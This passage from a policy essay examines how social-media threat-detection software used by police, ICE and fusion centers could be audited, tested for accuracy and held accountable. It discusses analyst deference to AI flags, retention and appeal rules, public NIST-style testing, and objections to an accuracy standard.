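Having a person review each flag, which is how agencies usually defend their tools, helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. Research in other fields suggests that even experts often aren't. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist in Cologne, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. They rated about four in five mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about one in five correctly, and even the very experienced rated fewer than half correctly.

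Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of fusion center analysts. They may defer more than radiologists do, because closing an alert is risky for the analyst and no test can settle whether a post is a real threat the way a biopsy can settle a cancer diagnosis. Or, after closing hundreds of false alerts, they may start closing them without reading them. In a George Washington University survey cited by the Brennan Center, fusion center analysts described suspicious activity reports as "white noise".

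Agencies could check analysts' judgment by planting test posts among the real flags. An analyst who escalates harmless posts with high scores is deferring to the software, while one who closes planted threats has stopped reading carefully or needs training. Agencies can also hide the score until the analyst has written a first judgment, limit how many flags one person handles in a shift, and protect analysts who close an alert for a sound, recorded reason.

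### Records, appeals and auditors

An audit needs a log of who searched, why, what the software returned and what happened next. *Police AI Policies* recommends that a department's chief AI officer audit its logs every year and refer violations to internal affairs. This would identify an officer who looked up a former girlfriend, but not a tool that is wrong 95% of the time, because an officer can follow every rule while using it. The audit would also lack independence because the chief AI officer works for the department. Boston's fusion center could not conduct even this audit because it has no central audit trail.

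The same model rules call for the shortest practicable retention period. A fusion center might delete unread flags after 30 days and closed alerts after 90, far shorter than the 75 years CBP keeps saved Babel X material. Auditors would need to draw their sample before deletion and remove names from the copies they keep.

Except in emergencies, the rules would also require a written agreement before a department shares data, stating what the recipient may do with it and for how long. If those agreements required each recipient to delete a report when the sender withdrew it, a detective who cleared Dana could withdraw the report on her and have every recipient delete it.

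Deciding whom to notify is harder. The model rules require police to disclose their use of AI to prosecutors if the investigation leads to a prosecution, but most people who are falsely flagged are never prosecuted. An agency could instead write to people once it closes a case, unless a judge agrees that the letter would endanger someone or spoil another investigation. Writing to everyone whose post an analyst had read would probably frighten more people than the reading did, so it makes more sense to notify only those whose names the agency shared or whose homes it visited.

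Somebody outside the unit that made the mistake should hear the appeal and have the power to delete the file and recall the copies. In February 2026, people who had observed immigration agents made a similar request, asking a federal judge to have existing records expunged, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026).

The right to sue for damages has supporters in both parties. The Brennan Center backs the Bivens Act, which would let people sue federal officials who violate their constitutional rights. A bill from Republican Rep. Harriet Hageman would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). Her bill targets censorship, but someone like Streever might be able to sue under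 it if AI had picked out his email. Marta could not, because she is not a citizen.

Purchasing contracts may be the quickest way to get better evidence, since an agency can set terms for a vendor without waiting for Congress. It could require the vendor to allow outside testing, announce every model change, hand over complete logs and accept lower payments if audited precision falls below a set minimum. ICE set no accuracy target when it sought a threat-monitoring contractor. The federal government can put similar terms in its grants to fusion centers, although in 2017 those grants supplied only about a third of the centers' funding.

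These systems also need independent oversight. The Brennan Center found that DHS's annual assessments of fusion centers relied on information the centers reported about themselves. The assessments' first stated goal was to communicate the centers' value. The Brennan Center proposed a special inspector general with a two-year term, followed by a permanent office with access to every fusion center's staff and databases. That office could have faulty reports removed from federal systems and suspend a fusion center's funding.

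Since then, oversight has shrunk. By February 2026 DHS had cut nearly all the line staff who handled civil rights complaints, according to the Brennan Center. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the DHS inspector general to investigate the department's surveillance tools (Sen. Kaine's office, *Warner, Kaine Demand Investigation into DHS Use of Surveillance Technology*).

### Face recognition as a model

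Public error testing could follow the example of face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, invites companies to submit their software, runs it on photographs they haven't seen, and publishes each program's error rates under the developer's name. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others. The published results let buyers and the public compare products without relying on vendors' claims.

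NIST could run a similar test for threat detection, using a secret collection of posts in several languages. It would be harder because reasonable people disagree about whether a post is a threat, whereas two photographs either show the same person or they don't. NIST could base its main results on posts on which a varied panel agreed, and report separately how software scored the disputed ones. The test would measure recall and false positive rates, but each agency would still have to measure precision on its own stream of posts.

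Public testing doesn't stop police from misusing a tool. In January 2020, a month after NIST published its findings, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft because software had matched a grainy still from the store's security video to his driver's license photo. He had not been in the store. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based solely on face recognition results. Threat detection needs a similar rule that a flag alone cannot justify sharing a report or visiting someone.

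### Objections to an accuracy standard

Agencies often say that publishing anything about their tools would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep keyword lists and thresholds secret, but a weak one for hiding error rates. Knowing that 5% of a fusion center's flags identify real threats would not help someone planning a shooting. NIST's method also lets an agency publish results without publishing the test.

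People who know about monitoring may switch to coded language or private chats, and careful attackers already do. Evasion gradually lowers a tool's recall, which is another reason to test the tool regularly. Police could announce that they do not search for opinions without helping anyone hide a threat.

Auditing costs little compared with the monitoring itself. If the panel spent an hour on each of 400 flags, at $100 an hour, the audit would cost $40,000. ICE's order with Amivero is worth up to $2.7 million a year, so an annual audit would add about 1.5% to the cost. A small police department might struggle to pay for an audit, but it could share an auditor with neighboring departments or do without the software.

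Civil liberties groups could object to accuracy standards altogether, because a standard might make surveillance look respectable and an agency could use a good score to justify a bigger contract. The agency could also define the tool's target to suit itself. A tool that found negative references to ICE could score almost perfectly, even though nearly everyone it flagged would be a lawful critic.

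The audit described above would catch this trick if it counted only threats of violence as correct flags, because the tool's precision would be close to zero. But ICE could say that the standard didn't apply because it was measuring public opinion or planning staffing, not detecting threats. Philadelphia's police similarly described their bulletin as "situational awareness". A legislature would therefore have to decide what agencies may search for before it asks how accurately they do it. Otherwise, an agency could pass every test in this section while keeping a list of people who complain about their electricity bills.

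Even a rule limited to threats would not remove the chilling effect, because people may hold back if they know an official is reading, however accurate the software is. Someone who thinks the police should never read strangers' political posts in bulk has no reason to accept a system whether its precision is 5% or 95%. That person has to accept that police would sometimes learn of a publicly announced attack only if somebody else reported it. Some lawful speakers will always be flagged, and supporters of monitoring have not yet said how many they would accept.
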